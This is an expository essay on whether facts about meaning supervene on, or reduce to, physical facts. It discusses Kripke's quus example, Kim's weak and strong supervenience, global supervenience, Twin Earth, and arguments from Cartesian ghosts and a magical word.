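# Semantic facts and physical facts: the difference between supervenience and reduction

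## Semantic facts, physical facts and the claim of nothing over and above

Words and thoughts have meanings. The word "dog" applies to dogs and not to protons, and a person can have beliefs about Vienna without ever having been there. Words and thoughts are also part of the physical world, since spoken words are patterns of sound, written words are patterns of ink, and thinking goes on in creatures with brains. Metaphysics and the philosophy of language ask how facts about meaning are related to physical facts. Many philosophers hold that two worlds alike in every physical respect are also alike in what words and thoughts mean. This is a modest claim of covariation, known as supervenience. Some philosophers go further and hold that facts about meaning are nothing over and above physical facts. This stronger claim usually belongs to a programme of reduction, which tries to show that one range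 of facts is really part of another. Supervenience does not by itself establish reduction, though it is easy to suppose that it does.

### What a speaker means by "plus"

A semantic fact is a fact about what an expression or a thought means, refers to or is true of. If a speaker, Ruth, means addition by the word "plus", that is an ordinary semantic fact. Saul Kripke introduced this example to philosophy through a puzzle in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982).

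Ruth has done only finitely many sums, and we may imagine that none of them involved a number as large as 57. Someone now asks her for 68 plus 57, and she answers "125". Kripke brings in a sceptic who insists that she should have said "5". The sceptic has no quarrel with arithmetic. He suggests that Ruth has all along used "plus" for a different function, quaddition (or "quus"):

x ⊕ y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
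x ⊕ y = 5, otherwise.

Every answer Ruth has ever given fits addition and quaddition equally well. If she meant quus, then "5" is the answer that accords with her past meaning.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* distinguishes two senses in which the answer "125" is correct. It is arithmetically correct because 125 is the sum of 68 and 57, which would be true even if nobody had ever spoken. It is meta-linguistically correct because Ruth means addition by "plus", and only this second sense involves a semantic fact. The sceptic asks what fact about Ruth makes it the case that she meant addition, and he lets her cite any kind of fact. He grants her a perfect memory, so he is not asking how she can know or remember what she meant. He concludes that there is no such fact. Someone who rejects that conclusion still faces the question, because anyone who thinks that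 Ruth does mean addition needs a view of what her meaning it consists in, even if the view is that it does not consist in anything else.

The example does not have to be mathematical. Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, recalls Kripke's invented word "tabair", which applies to chairs at the base of the Eiffel Tower and to tables everywhere else. If a person has never seen a table at the base of the tower, their past use of "table" fits either meaning.

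Some semantic facts depend only on the rules of a language. Gasparri (2021), in *Semantic Supervenience*, gives the example that "Il neige à Paris" is true in French if and only if it is snowing in Paris. Others also depend on the world outside the language, such as the fact that "a magical winged horse" refers to nothing. Gasparri counts both as semantic, as most of the literature does.

### Physical facts and the wider class of non-semantic facts

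Non-semantic facts are all the others. Gasparri's examples include having a single natural satellite and being the former capital of West Germany, and he would also count an invisible ectoplasmic object beside his laptop if there were one. In Ruth's case they include the state of her neurons, the noises she makes, and her whole schooling, so long as we describe it without mentioning what anyone's words meant. Her intention to add is a semantic fact, because what a thought is about is a semantic matter too. A theorist who explains the meaning of "plus" by Ruth's intention to use it for addition has therefore moved the question from her word to her thought.

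Physical facts form a narrower class that is harder to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism* (2001) offers two definitions. A physical property is either the sort that physical theory describes, such as mass, or the sort that rocks, planets and their constituents have. Carl Hempel raised a well-known dilemma for the first definition. Today's physics is presumably incomplete, so the claim that everything is physical by its standards is probably false. But the claim that everything is physical by the standards of a finished physics looks empty, because nobody knows what that physics will contain. This dilemma matters less for the question about meaning, since hardly anyone thinks that "means addition" is or will be a basic term of physics.

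In a broad usage, a property also counts as physical if it is definable in terms of the properties of physics or grounded in them (roughly, if things have it in virtue of those properties). That usage would undermine the inquiry, because if the property of meaning addition were itself physical in this sense, the claim that meaning covaries with the physical would partly be the claim that meaning covaries with itself.

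It matters which facts we choose as the base, the facts on which semantic facts are supposed to depend. Someone who believes that felt experience is not physical may think that words for feelings get their meaning partly from the feelings. She can then accept that meaning depends on non-semantic facts but deny that it depends on physical ones.

### Possible worlds and the two theses

Philosophers state these claims in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. In one possible world, Ruth's teachers taught her to use "plus" for multiplication, and in another she never learned to speak. A truth is metaphysically necessary if it holds in every possible world, including worlds with other laws of nature. The standard example is that water is H2O. A truth is nomologically necessary, which is a weaker condition, if it holds in every world that shares our laws. The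 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) illustrates this with the Wiedemann–Franz law, which ties a metal's electrical conductivity to its thermal conductivity. Given our laws, two metals cannot differ in one without differing in the other, but under different laws they could.

The distinction decides how much a claim of covariation is worth. Picture a dualist about meaning, who holds that Ruth's meaning addition is something quite different in nature from anything physical, and that special laws of nature attach it to her brain and behaviour. This dualist agrees that in every world with our laws a physical duplicate of Ruth's world contains a Ruth who means addition. So a claim that is to separate physicalists from dualists has to concern all possible worlds. (Some philosophers think that the laws of nature could not have been otherwise. If they are right, the line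 between the two kinds of necessity goes, and even this dualist gets covariation in every world.)

With metaphysical necessity understood, the two theses read as follows.

- Any possible world that is physically exactly like ours is semantically exactly like ours.
- Semantic facts are nothing over and above physical facts.

According to the covariation thesis, Ruth's "plus" does not mean quus in any world that matches ours particle for particle. The thesis of nothing over and above says that the fact that she means addition by "plus" adds nothing to the world beyond the physical facts.

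David Lewis gave an example in which supervenience and the claim of nothing over and above both plainly hold. A dot-matrix picture may be symmetrical or cluttered, but it consists only of dots and blank spaces. Two pictures can't differ in symmetry without differing in their dots, and the symmetry is nothing but a pattern in those dots. We can explain this covariation because we know what it is for an arrangement of dots to be symmetrical, but there is no agreed account of this kind for what it is to mean addition.

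Without such a recipe, a dualist about meaning can accept the covariation thesis in full and still deny that semantic facts are nothing over and above physical facts. She can drop the special laws and hold that physical facts metaphysically necessitate semantic facts, although the two are wholly distinct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the corresponding view of the mind under the name "necessitation dualism". Some philosophers reply that the view is incoherent, citing Hume's principle that there are no necessary connections between distinct existences. While that principle remains in dispute, one cannot simply assume that covariation entails the stronger thesis.

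### From "in virtue of" to "supervene"

Philosophers of language often move from one idea to the other without comment. In *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role* (1991), Fodor and Lepore ask where semantic properties come from. They write that it cannot be a brute fact that "dog" means dog and not proton; the word must have some non-semantic property in virtue of which it means what it does. They then restate the point in what they call the standard jargon of philosophy: "semantic properties must supervene on nonsemantic properties". Gasparri quotes the passage as an example of how readily philosophers assume semantic supervenience without argument.

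The restatement loses the one-way direction of "in virtue of". If Ruth means addition in virtue of her training and habits, then she does not have them in virtue of meaning addition. Covariation, however, can run both ways. In *Supervenience*, Bennett (2025) gives the example of a circle's area and radius. Neither can differ without a difference in the other, but they cannot each fix the other. Bennett reports that most philosophers agree that there is a true supervenience claim wherever one thing really determines another, but that the converse fails. Fodor and Lepore can infer supervenience from "in virtue of", but supervenience alone does not justify the reverse inference.

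Some of their uses of the word survive this. According to one old theory, an expression gets its meaning from its relation to things in the world. They report an objection that goes back to Frege: "the Morning Star" and "the Evening Star" both attach to Venus but differ in meaning. Covariation is the right test here, because a single pair of expressions that are alike in the proposed base but differ in meaning is enough to refute the theory.

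Matters are different when Fodor and Lepore ask what semantic properties do supervene on. If the question is only about covariation, it has a trivial answer, which is everything non-semantic. If the meaning of "plus" covaries with how people use it, then it also covaries with how people use it together with the number of Jupiter's moons, because any two worlds that match in both use and number of moons also match in use. But Fodor and Lepore want to know which facts give words their meanings, and the number of moons isn't one of them. When they describe the candidate theories, they slip back into saying that "dog" means dog *because of* some relation between the word and the animal.

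They add that they are not insisting on physicalism. Semantic properties might turn out to rest on something irreducibly intentional, epistemological or teleological, as long as that basis is not itself semantic. Getting from their passage to the claim that meaning is nothing over and above the physical takes two more steps. The first is from the non-semantic to the physical, and the second is from covariation to whatever "nothing over and above" adds to it.

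### What "nothing over and above" might mean

What it adds is not obvious. Applied to Ruth, the phrase could come to any of these:

- "Ruth means addition by 'plus'" has the same meaning as some sentence in physical vocabulary, so that one could in principle translate it.
- Meaning addition is the same property as some physical property, as being water is the same property as being H2O, whatever the words mean.
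- Physical facts explain her meaning addition. It might consist, for example, in her having some state that plays a certain role in her life, where a state of her brain plays that role.
- Physical facts ground the semantic fact: she means addition in virtue of them.
- Someone who already believes in the physical facts takes on no further ontological commitment by believing that she means addition.

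Peter van Inwagen complained in 1994 that the phrase "nothing over and above" is slippery and that "what it means is never explained by its employers", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports. He was criticizing the doctrine that any things whatever, such as a trout and a turkey, make up a further object that is nothing over and above them. The complaint also applies to non-reductive physicalists, who describe mental properties as distinct from physical properties but nothing over and above them. A critic who takes the phrase to mean identity will see this as a contradiction.

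Philosophers have since tried to give a better account of "nothing over and above". Tiehen (2018), in *Physicalism*, surveys four proposals: supervenience, entailment knowable by reasoning alone, realization (playing a role, as in the third reading above) and grounding. He finds progress but no generally accepted account. Supervenience, he notes, was the standard answer for years. If it were correct, the two theses about Ruth would be the same thesis, and no argument would be needed to get from one to the other. One reason to resist this answer is that the dualist who believes in necessary connections accepts the supervenience but insists that meaning is something more.

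The ontological commitment reading has its own difficulty, because if meaning addition is a distinct property, anyone who believes in it seems to believe in one more thing. Jonathan Schaffer and Karen Bennett answer that grounded things add to the total number of things but do not count against a theory's simplicity. That may satisfy a philosopher who wants a short list of fundamental ingredients. But Ruth's brain and vocal cords already seem to account for the sound she makes when she says "125", and anyone who wonders how her meaning addition can also help cause it may want the semantic property to be identical to a physical one.

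### Why physicalists care about meaning

Physicalism is the thesis that everything is physical, or at least stands in some suitably close relation to the physical. Its defenders accept that there are courts, marriages and beliefs, so they have to explain how these fit into a physical world. Philosophers of mind usually see two main obstacles, the felt quality of experience and intentionality, which is the "aboutness" by which a thought or a word concerns something beyond itself. Ruth's case helps show why intentionality is a problem. What she means by "plus" determines the right answer to endlessly many questions she will never hear, even those she would get wrong. It is hard to point to anything in her body or behaviour that does the same.

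In *Psychosemantics* (1987), Jerry Fodor expects that when physicists finish their catalogue of the ultimate properties of things, it will include spin, charm and charge, but not aboutness. He concludes that "If aboutness is real, it must be really something else." Boghossian quotes the passage at length in *Naturalizing Content*. Fodor is not denying that aboutness exists. Segal, who opens *Keep Making Sense* with the same passage, wonders why so many undergraduates confuse reducing the mental with eliminating it. But Fodor is less definite about how semantic properties relate to other properties. He says they are real in virtue of their identity with other properties, "or maybe their supervenience on" them, and puts a question mark after the phrase. Identity would meet his demand that aboutness be something else, but supervenience might not, because semantic properties could covary with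 other properties and still be distinct from them.

Some philosophers feel this pressure less than others. Ned Block and David Chalmers both regard experience as more troubling for physicalism than intentionality, and Chalmers calls intentionality a problem but experience a mystery. According to Verheggen, philosophers still offer reductive answers to Kripke's sceptic, and a growing body of work tries to clarify meaning without explaining it in other terms.

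Boghossian sees no obvious reason why a property must be identical with physical properties, or supervene on them, to be real. He thinks intentional properties cannot be identical with physical ones, so supervenience is the only plausible form of the requirement, and he denies that supervenience is self-evident. He allows that the concept of a moral property makes a weak form of supervenience evident, because someone who judges two cases morally different while taking them to be alike in every other respect has not grasped what a moral judgment is. But he thinks reflecting on the concept of meaning or aboutness reveals no comparable connection to the physical, so physicalists still need an argument even for covariation.

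## What a supervenience claim says and what it leaves out

The slogan that there can be no semantic difference without a difference in the base facts leaves two questions open. One is what we are comparing, which might be two people in the same world, people in different worlds, or whole worlds. The other is how much of the world belongs in the base. A philosopher has to answer both before arguing that meaning covaries with the physical.

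### Weak and strong supervenience

Let A be a set of properties that supposedly supervene, such as meaning addition by "plus", and let B be the set of base properties. Two definitions that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Jaegwon Kim compare individuals:

- A weakly supervenes on B if and only if, for every world w and all x and y in w: if x and y share all their B-properties in w, they share all their A-properties in w.
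- A strongly supervenes on B if and only if, for all worlds w1 and w2, every x in w1 and every y in w2: if x has the same B-properties in w1 as y has in w2, then x has the same A-properties in w1 as y has in w2.

Strong supervenience entails weak supervenience, since w1 and w2 may be the same world, but weak supervenience does not entail strong. Let U be Ruth's pattern of use for "plus", a long series of correct sums with numbers below 57. Suppose everyone with pattern U means addition in world 1 and quaddition in world 2. Neither world contains two speakers who use the word alike but mean different things by it, and if the same is true of all other worlds, meaning weakly supervenes on use. But Ruth in world 1 and her counterpart in world 2 share pattern U and mean different things, so strong supervenience fails.

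The proviso about all other worlds is essential because a supervenience thesis covers every world. Two worlds can therefore refute the thesis but not establish it. Paull and Sider (1992) make this point in *In Defense of Global Supervenience* against Bradford Petrie, who had tried to show that one kind of supervenience holds without another by describing just two worlds.

The weak thesis won't satisfy anyone who thinks that use fixes meaning, because it allows that Ruth could have meant quaddition while using the word exactly as she does. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Determination*, weak supervenience does not support even a simple conditional such as "if there were another speaker with this pattern of use, she would mean addition too". The weak thesis is also puzzling if it holds alone. If pattern U can go with addition in one world and with quaddition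 in another, why can't a single world contain a speaker of each kind? Simon Blackburn raised this question about moral properties, and called the restriction that needs explaining a ban on mixed worlds.

The ban is sometimes easy to explain. If two people in the same world have asserted exactly the same propositions, either both have asserted something true or neither has. Two people in different worlds may assert the same propositions and differ in this respect, because the facts that make the propositions true or false may differ. The facts that speakers in the same world share, which lie outside both of them, explain the uniformity within each world. A defender of merely weak supervenience for meaning would have to find something that similarly explains why meaning is uniform within each world.

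### How the word entered philosophy

In ordinary English, to supervene is to arrive as an addition, as when a fever supervenes on an injury. The British philosopher Lloyd Morgan used the word in roughly this sense in 1923, for new qualities that emerge unpredictably from simpler ones. The present philosophical sense is close to the opposite, since what supervenes comes automatically with whatever it supervenes on.

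The idea in this sense is older than the word "supervenience". In *The Conception of Intrinsic Value*, Moore (1922) calls a kind of value intrinsic when whether a thing has it depends solely on the thing's own nature. He contrasts this with the theory that "better" just means "favoured by evolution". That theory makes value objective but not intrinsic, because the type of creature that evolution favours over another could be the less favoured one under different circumstances or laws of nature. Moore holds that if a thing has an intrinsic value, anything exactly like it must have that value to the same degree, whatever the circumstances.

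R. M. Hare introduced the word "supervenience" into ethics in print in 1952, though he later recalled that people in Oxford were already using it in the 1940s. In his example, one cannot call St Francis a good man and also say that another man might have been in the same circumstances and behaved in the same way, but differed only in not being good. Donald Davidson brought the word into the philosophy of mind. His "Mental Events" (1970) describes mental characteristics as "in some sense dependent, or supervenient, on physical characteristics". He explained this as meaning that no two events could be alike in all physical respects but differ in some mental respect.

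Davidson uses "dependent" and "supervenient" as near synonyms in that sentence, and much of the later literature is about whether they are. Hare and Davidson both said afterwards that they had intended only weak supervenience. Kim had argued that strong supervenience would commit Davidson to strict laws connecting the mental with the physical, and Davidson denied that there are such laws.

### Twin Earth and the width of the base

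In the example of worlds 1 and 2, the base was only a speaker's use of one word. Hilary Putnam argued in "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975) that even a base that included everything about the speaker's body, down to its molecules, would be too narrow.

Putnam imagines a planet called Twin Earth that is almost exactly like Earth. Its lakes and seas contain a liquid that tastes like water, quenches thirst and is called "water" by the inhabitants. But the liquid is not H2O. It has a long chemical formula that Putnam abbreviates as XYZ. In 1750 nobody on either planet knew the relevant chemistry. Oscar1 on Earth and his counterpart Oscar2 on Twin Earth had matching beliefs, feelings and inner monologues, yet Oscar1's word "water" applied to H2O and Oscar2's to XYZ. Putnam explains that when a speaker points to a glass and says "this is water", the speaker means the word to apply to whatever is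 the same liquid as the stuff their community usually calls "water". It can take a great deal of science to discover whether something is the same liquid.

A human body is largely water, so the two Oscars cannot match molecule for molecule. Another of Putnam's examples avoids this difficulty. He says that he cannot tell an elm from a beech and has the same concept of both. His word "elm" still refers to elms, because others in his community can tell the trees apart. Putnam calls this the division of linguistic labour. Suppose that speakers on Twin Earth use "elm" for beeches and "beech" for elms, and that Putnam has a molecule-for-molecule double there. The double refers to beeches when he says "elm", so Putnam concludes that "'meanings' just ain't in the head".

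Both planets belong to the same possible world, so the example counts against even the weak supervenience of meaning on the speaker's body, and therefore against strong supervenience too. Even if the two men share an ingredient of meaning, perhaps a concept or a stereotype, and differ only in what their words apply to, what a word applies to is itself a semantic fact, so not all semantic facts supervene on the body.

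Putnam's argument concerns words, and Tyler Burge extended the point to thoughts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Mind* describes his case, in which your duplicate lives among people who regularly use "arthritis" for various conditions besides inflammation of the joints. The thoughts your duplicate expresses with the word then seem to differ in content from yours. So the base has to include other speakers as well as liquids and trees.

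One way to include them is to keep strong supervenience and add extrinsic properties, which a person has because of how other things are, to the base. In *Global Supervenience Without Reducibility*, Leuenberger (2018) considers someone who matches him in every intrinsic physical property but lives in a world that contains "schmold" instead of gold, and so does not share his thoughts about gold. The two differ in an extrinsic physical property, because only Leuenberger lives in a world where something has a nucleus with 79 protons.

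We can't easily know in advance which extrinsic properties to include in the base. If we include too few, another variant of Twin Earth may refute the thesis. If we include the property of living in a world with a particular complete physical description, two people count as alike in the base only when their entire worlds match physically, so we are then comparing worlds rather than individuals.

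### Comparing whole worlds

For these reasons the plausible thesis about meaning is a global one. A first version is that any two worlds with the same overall pattern of base properties also have the same overall pattern of semantic properties. To make "same pattern" exact, philosophers use mappings. A mapping in this sense pairs every inhabitant of w1 with exactly one inhabitant of w2, and leaves nobody and nothing out on either side. It preserves a property if each thing in w1 has the property just when its partner in w2 has it. It preserves a relation, such as referring to, if things in w1 stand in the relation just when their partners do. The definition is then:

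A globally supervenes on B if and only if, for all worlds w1 and w2, every mapping between them that preserves all B-properties and B-relations also preserves all A-properties and A-relations.

Hattiangadi (2017) states the supervenience of the semantic in terms of such mappings, though only in order to argue against it.

Putnam and his double are not a counterexample to this thesis, as long as the base includes relations. The mapping of our world onto itself that swaps the two men and leaves everything else in place preserves the intrinsic properties of their bodies, but not the relation of living on the same planet as certain botanists who say "elm" when they see elms. Since the mapping does not preserve the base, the thesis does not require it to preserve meaning.

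The word "every" in the definition also matters. A weaker version requires only that if some mapping preserves the base, then some mapping, perhaps a different one, preserves the semantic properties. Suppose that Ruth and Otto are the only speakers in w1, and that by "plus" Ruth means addition and Otto means quaddition. World w2 is the same in every base respect, but there Ruth's counterpart means quaddition and Otto's means addition. The mapping that pairs each speaker with his or her own counterpart preserves the base but not the meanings. The mapping that pairs Ruth with Otto's counterpart and Otto with Ruth's preserves the meanings but not the base. The weaker version is therefore satisfied, although two people have exchanged meanings with no change in anything else. Gasparri rejects it for a similar reason, because it would not guarantee that "iron" keeps its meaning in a world that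 duplicates everything that fixes its meaning here.

Strong supervenience entails global supervenience, because if matching in the base guarantees matching in meaning one individual at a time, any mapping that preserves the first preserves the second. Paull and Sider show that the converse fails. They define a property M, modelled on the examples of Putnam and Burge:

x has M if and only if x has P and something has Q.

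Suppose one world contains a, which has only P, and b, which has only Q, while another world contains a single thing, c, which has only P. Then a has M and c lacks it, although a and c are alike in P and Q, so M does not strongly supervene on P and Q. M does supervene on them globally, because its definition gives the same result in any two worlds with the same distribution of P and Q.

Kim objected that global supervenience is too weak to count as dependence because it constrains only pairs of worlds that match completely in the base. In one version of his example, a world differs from ours in having one extra ammonia molecule in one of Saturn's rings. By itself, the global thesis allows everybody in that world to mean quaddition by "plus", or to mean nothing at all.

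Paull and Sider answer that strong supervenience has the same feature, since it permits great differences between two people whose brains differ by one atom. They also appeal to the principle that, for any object in any possible world, there is a possible world that contains only a duplicate of that object, along with the duplicate's parts and whatever its existence entails. Applied to meaning, the argument is that what people on Earth mean depends either only on how things are on Earth or on more than that. If it depends only on Earth, then a world containing just a duplicate of our Earth and a world containing just a duplicate of the Earth in Kim's world match physically but differ semantically. This contradicts global supervenience, so Kim's world was never possible. If no region that leaves out the extra molecule is enough to fix what people mean, then meaning depends on that molecule,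 which would be bizarre but would still be dependence on the physical.

The answer is good, but its force comes partly from the added principle and from our rough idea of which facts matter to meaning. Global supervenience alone does not distinguish the botanists from the rings of Saturn. Paull and Sider also accept Kim's point that supervenience provides at most what he calls functional dependence, in which the base properties settle the others. This does not make the base properties prior, because the others may also settle them.

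### Covariation without dependence

Supervenience does not imply priority because covariation and dependence have different logical properties. Most philosophers take dependence to be irreflexive (nothing depends on itself) and asymmetric (if one thing depends on another, the second does not depend on the first). Supervenience, however, is reflexive. Semantic properties supervene on themselves, since no two speakers can differ in what they mean without differing in what they mean. This would be true even if meaning had nothing to do with the physical world.

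Supervenience is not asymmetric either. It sometimes runs in only one direction. The physical does not supervene on the mental, for example, because a washing machine and a paper bag differ physically but are alike in having no mental properties. In other cases it runs in both directions, as with a circle's area and radius. For any property F, being F supervenes on not being F, because two things cannot differ in whether they are F without differing in whether they are not F. Meaning addition by "plus" therefore supervenes on *not* meaning addition by "plus", and vice versa, although nobody means addition in virtue of not meaning it.

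Bennett recommends that we normally read a supervenience claim as ending with an unspoken "and not vice versa". This captures what most speakers intend, but one-way covariation is still not dependence. Everything is identical with itself in every world, so no two things can differ in self-identity at all. It follows that no two things can differ in self-identity without also differing in whether they are antiques, which means that self-identity supervenes on being an antique. The converse fails, since a Regency chair and a new one differ in whether they are antiques but are both self-identical. The covariation therefore runs in only one direction, yet being self-identical does not depend on being an antique. Similarly, being both a kangaroo and not a kangaroo supervenes on being dusty, because nothing can have that impossible property and so no two things can differ in it.

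Some facts about meaning may belong in this trivial class. A logician can define a language as a pairing of expressions with meanings, so that a different pairing would be a different language. If the definition pairs "plus" with addition, then "plus" means addition in that language in every possible world, so this fact supervenes even on the number of Jupiter's moons. The interesting question is what makes Ruth a speaker of that language rather than one in which "plus" means quaddition.

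A property can supervene on a set of base properties even if none of them entails it, where one property entails another if, necessarily, whatever has the first has the second. Let the base contain two properties, P and Q, and let the supervening set contain only the conjunctive property of having both. If one thing has both and another does not, they must differ in P or in Q, so the conjunctive property supervenes. But neither P nor Q entails it, since a thing may have one without the other. Adding conjunctions and other compounds to the base restores the entailment, but this assumes that such compounds are genuine properties of the same kind. Entailment without supervenience is also possible. Being a brother entails being a sibling, but being a sibling does not supervene on being a brother. A woman with a sister and a man who is an only child are alike in not being brothers, yet only the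 woman is a sibling.

Some philosophers build the entailment into the definition. In a second formulation of strong supervenience, also due to Kim, the symbol □ means "necessarily":

□∀x∀F∈A [Fx → ∃G∈B (Gx & □∀y(Gy → Fy))]

This means that, necessarily, if anything has a property F from A, it has some property G from B such that, necessarily, whatever has G has F. If we delete the second □, we get the corresponding weak thesis. The second formulation rules out a spirit who means addition by "plus" but has no physical properties, because she has no physical property to guarantee her meaning, unless we count the mere lack of mass or charge as one. The definition in terms of worlds allows such a spirit, provided that all spirits without physical properties mean the same thing. Because it allows meaning with no physical basis, that definition is a poor statement of the idea that meaning depends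 on the physical.

### Which worlds, and why the pattern holds

All these definitions quantify over worlds. If they cover only worlds with our laws of nature, a dualist who believes in special laws for meaning can accept even the strong and global theses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, just about everyone in the philosophy of mind accepts some version of supervenience, including Cartesian dualists. People who disagree about zombies, creatures physically like us but without experience, mostly agree that our laws of nature exclude them. They disagree about whether zombies are possible under any laws.

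The example of worlds 1 and 2 can illustrate the dualist's view. Suppose that in each world some law assigns one meaning to each pattern of use, and that the laws differ from world to world. Then meaning weakly supervenes on use across all worlds. It strongly supervenes on use among worlds that share the laws of world 1, but not across all worlds. The laws also explain why no world is mixed.

Physicalists therefore need metaphysical necessity, but properties can covary with metaphysical necessity without one depending on the other, as the examples of self-identity and of the spirit show. A true supervenience claim describes a pattern across worlds, and as Blackburn put it in a remark that Bennett quotes, "What is interesting is the reason why it holds". That reason differs from case to case. Being water cannot vary independently of being H2O because they are one property, and a metal's two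 conductivities vary together because of a law. Self-identity covaries with everything because it never varies.

People can agree that legal facts supervene on non-legal facts and still disagree about what makes something illegal. Rosen (2010) lists the claim that if it is illegal to keep a tiger as a pet in Princeton, some non-legal facts make it so, alongside the claim that there are no brute semantic facts, such as a brute fact that Jones means addition. Legal positivists think that the facts behind the law are wholly social, such as the acts of officials, while their opponents think that moral facts often contribute as well. Both sides can agree that two worlds alike in all non-legal respects have the same laws about tigers. If basic moral principles hold in every world, both sides can even agree that the law covaries with non-moral facts alone, because principles that never vary make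 no difference to any pattern of covariation.

Theorists of meaning can be in the same position. One may hold that Ruth means addition because of how she is disposed to answer, and another that she means it because of the practice of the people who taught her. Both can accept that no world physically identical to ours contains a Ruth who means quaddition.

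## Whether semantic facts supervene at all

Any reduction that shows semantic facts to be nothing over and above physical facts entails that they supervene on physical facts. If meaning addition by "plus" is a physical property, then a speaker cannot mean addition by it in one world and quaddition in a physically identical one. A single clear example of two such worlds would therefore defeat any such reduction. Stephen Kearns and Ofra Magidor proposed several in "Semantic Sovereignty" (2012).

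### A base of all non-semantic facts

Kearns and Magidor's main argument is against the thesis that semantic facts supervene on "use facts". Child (2019), in *Meaning, Use, and Supervenience*, explains that these include much more than how people use words. They also include the speech of the whole community, the physical environment and, if there are such facts, facts about which properties are more natural than others. (On a view that goes back to David Lewis, "plus" means addition partly because addition is a more natural function than quaddition.) Gasparri includes every non-semantic fact in the base.

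If meaning supervenes on physical facts, it also supervenes on the wider base of non-semantic facts, because physical facts are non-semantic. The converse does not hold, and some of Kearns and Magidor's examples threaten only supervenience on the physical. In one example, a world physically like ours also contains ghosts who speak English. The ghosts' use of a word could give it a meaning it lacks here, even though every human body behaves as it does in our world. Kearns and Magidor accept that this example does not threaten supervenience on the wider base, because the two worlds differ in how speakers use the word.

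Gasparri adapts a quicker argument against the narrower thesis from a 1998 paper by Thomas. A man listens to a song and says "This makes me feel so good!" His zombie twin makes the same sounds but feels nothing, so only the man's utterance is true. Therefore, if consciousness does not supervene on the physical, neither does the truth of some utterances about it.

If zombies are possible, a man could say truly that he is in pain while his physically identical twin, who feels nothing, says the same words falsely. This tells us little about meaning. Whether an utterance is true depends on its subject matter as well as on what it says, so if anything fails to supervene on the physical, the truth of some possible statements about it fails to supervene too. The twin's words could mean exactly what the man's do and still be false. The meanings differ too only if words for feelings get their meaning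 partly from feelings. Even then, the wider supervenience thesis is safe, because its base already includes feelings. But a reductionist who wants a purely physical base, and who counts such truths as semantic, has to deny that zombies are possible.

The obvious way to attack the wider thesis is to swap two meanings while keeping everything else the same, but this is difficult because the swap can change what people do. In one of Gasparri's examples, "blue" means red in another world and "red" means blue. Someone shows Rebecca a blue mug and asks her to write down its colour. If she knows what the words mean in her world, she writes "red" there and "blue" here, so the marks on the paper differ. Kearns and Magidor avoid this problem in their three cases by looking for semantic differences that never affect what anybody does.

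### Purely semantic ghosts

The ghosts in the first case have fewer properties than the English-speaking ones. They have beliefs and desires but no non-semantic properties, or at least no interesting ones. Kearns and Magidor say that such beings are easy to conceive of and seem to be what philosophers call Cartesian minds. If whatever is conceivable is possible, some possible world duplicates ours in every non-semantic respect and also contains a few of these ghosts. That world contains thoughts that ours lacks. Some human utterances would also differ in truth value there. For example, "every thinker has a body" might be true in our world but would be false in that one.

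Strictly, the example needs adjusting, because the extra ghost has no suitable partner in our world. No mapping therefore preserves the base, and the thesis places no condition on these two worlds. We can fix this by giving each world one ghost, with one thinking about Vienna and the other about Paris.

Child replies that Kearns and Magidor assert, rather than argue, that supervenience is false, because to suppose that something could have semantic properties and no others just is to suppose that semantic properties do not supervene. Gasparri asks why the ghost exists in one world and not in the other. If there is a non-semantic reason, the worlds are not non-semantic duplicates. If there is no reason, the case assumes that semantic facts can vary brutely, which is the point in dispute. He compares the case to an otherwise ordinary kitchen sink that is in perpetual bliss. The description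 contains no obvious contradiction, but no physicalist would abandon physicalism because of it.

The weakness of the ghost example is that the only reason to think ghosts possible is that the story sounds coherent. Its inconsistency with supervenience is not in itself a fault, because any counterexample is inconsistent with the thesis it is meant to refute. Comparing the ghosts to Cartesian minds doesn't help much, because a Cartesian mind is usually supposed to have sensations and to move a body, and these are non-semantic facts about it. It is not clear that we can conceive of a subject without them, who believes that it is raining although the belief has no cause, no effects, and no accompanying feeling.

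Child cites two older arguments against purely mental subjects. The first, from Kant and P. F. Strawson, is that we can make sense of an individual subject only if it has properties other than thoughts. The second, from Wittgenstein, is that we cannot make sense of a mental life without a body and behaviour to express it. Child finds both compelling but admits that not every philosopher does.

A reductionist might accept that the ghosts are possible and restrict the thesis to worlds that duplicate ours and contain nothing extra. But if a ghost can believe that it is raining without having any non-semantic properties, then believing that it is raining is not identical with any non-semantic property, even in us.

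### The magical word

The second case concerns a word that nobody ever utters. Two worlds have exactly the same history, and in neither does anyone at any time say "abra". In one of them, however, the word is magical: anyone who uttered it would turn rocks into unicorns. Kearns and Magidor hold that the worlds differ semantically and in no other way. Gasparri separates three premises that they need:

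- "Abra" is a semantic entity, because people could utter it, and people can utter only semantic entities.
- Its magical power is one of its illocutionary properties, which concern the acts that people perform in saying something. By saying "I promise", for example, a speaker makes a promise.
- If two semantic entities differ in their illocutionary properties, they differ semantically.

Kearns and Magidor support the first premise by distinguishing uttering a word from producing its sound. Someone in a phonetics experiment might produce the sound of "cat" by running three speech sounds together as instructed, without uttering the word.

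Gasparri rejects all three premises. Against the first, he describes a game in which players invent nonsense sentences such as "Pip frew a meebot" and say them aloud. It seems natural to describe the players as uttering sentences, although the sentences mean nothing. Against the second, he says that turning rocks into unicorns is a causal power, not a semantic one. The magic would work just as well whether "Abra" was meaningless or named the third largest crater on Mars. If the word "promise" vanished from English, speakers could agree on another word to replace it, but no agreement among ordinary speakers could give a word the power to transform rocks. Against the third, he imagines a society of octopus lovers with a rule that saying "octopus" before its disciplinary panel guarantees the speaker's sincerity. The word has acquired a new function but still means octopus.

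These replies depend partly on intuitions about what counts as uttering, as Gasparri concedes. Child grants more to the argument but still blocks it. In his version, uttering "cat" to refer to cats would turn the listener into a unicorn. He agrees that this is a semantic difference between the worlds but denies that it is the only difference. In both worlds, anyone who makes the sound "cat" in the right circumstances counts as uttering the word. So making the sound in those circumstances would have different effects in the two worlds, and we can describe this difference in dispositions without mentioning meaning.

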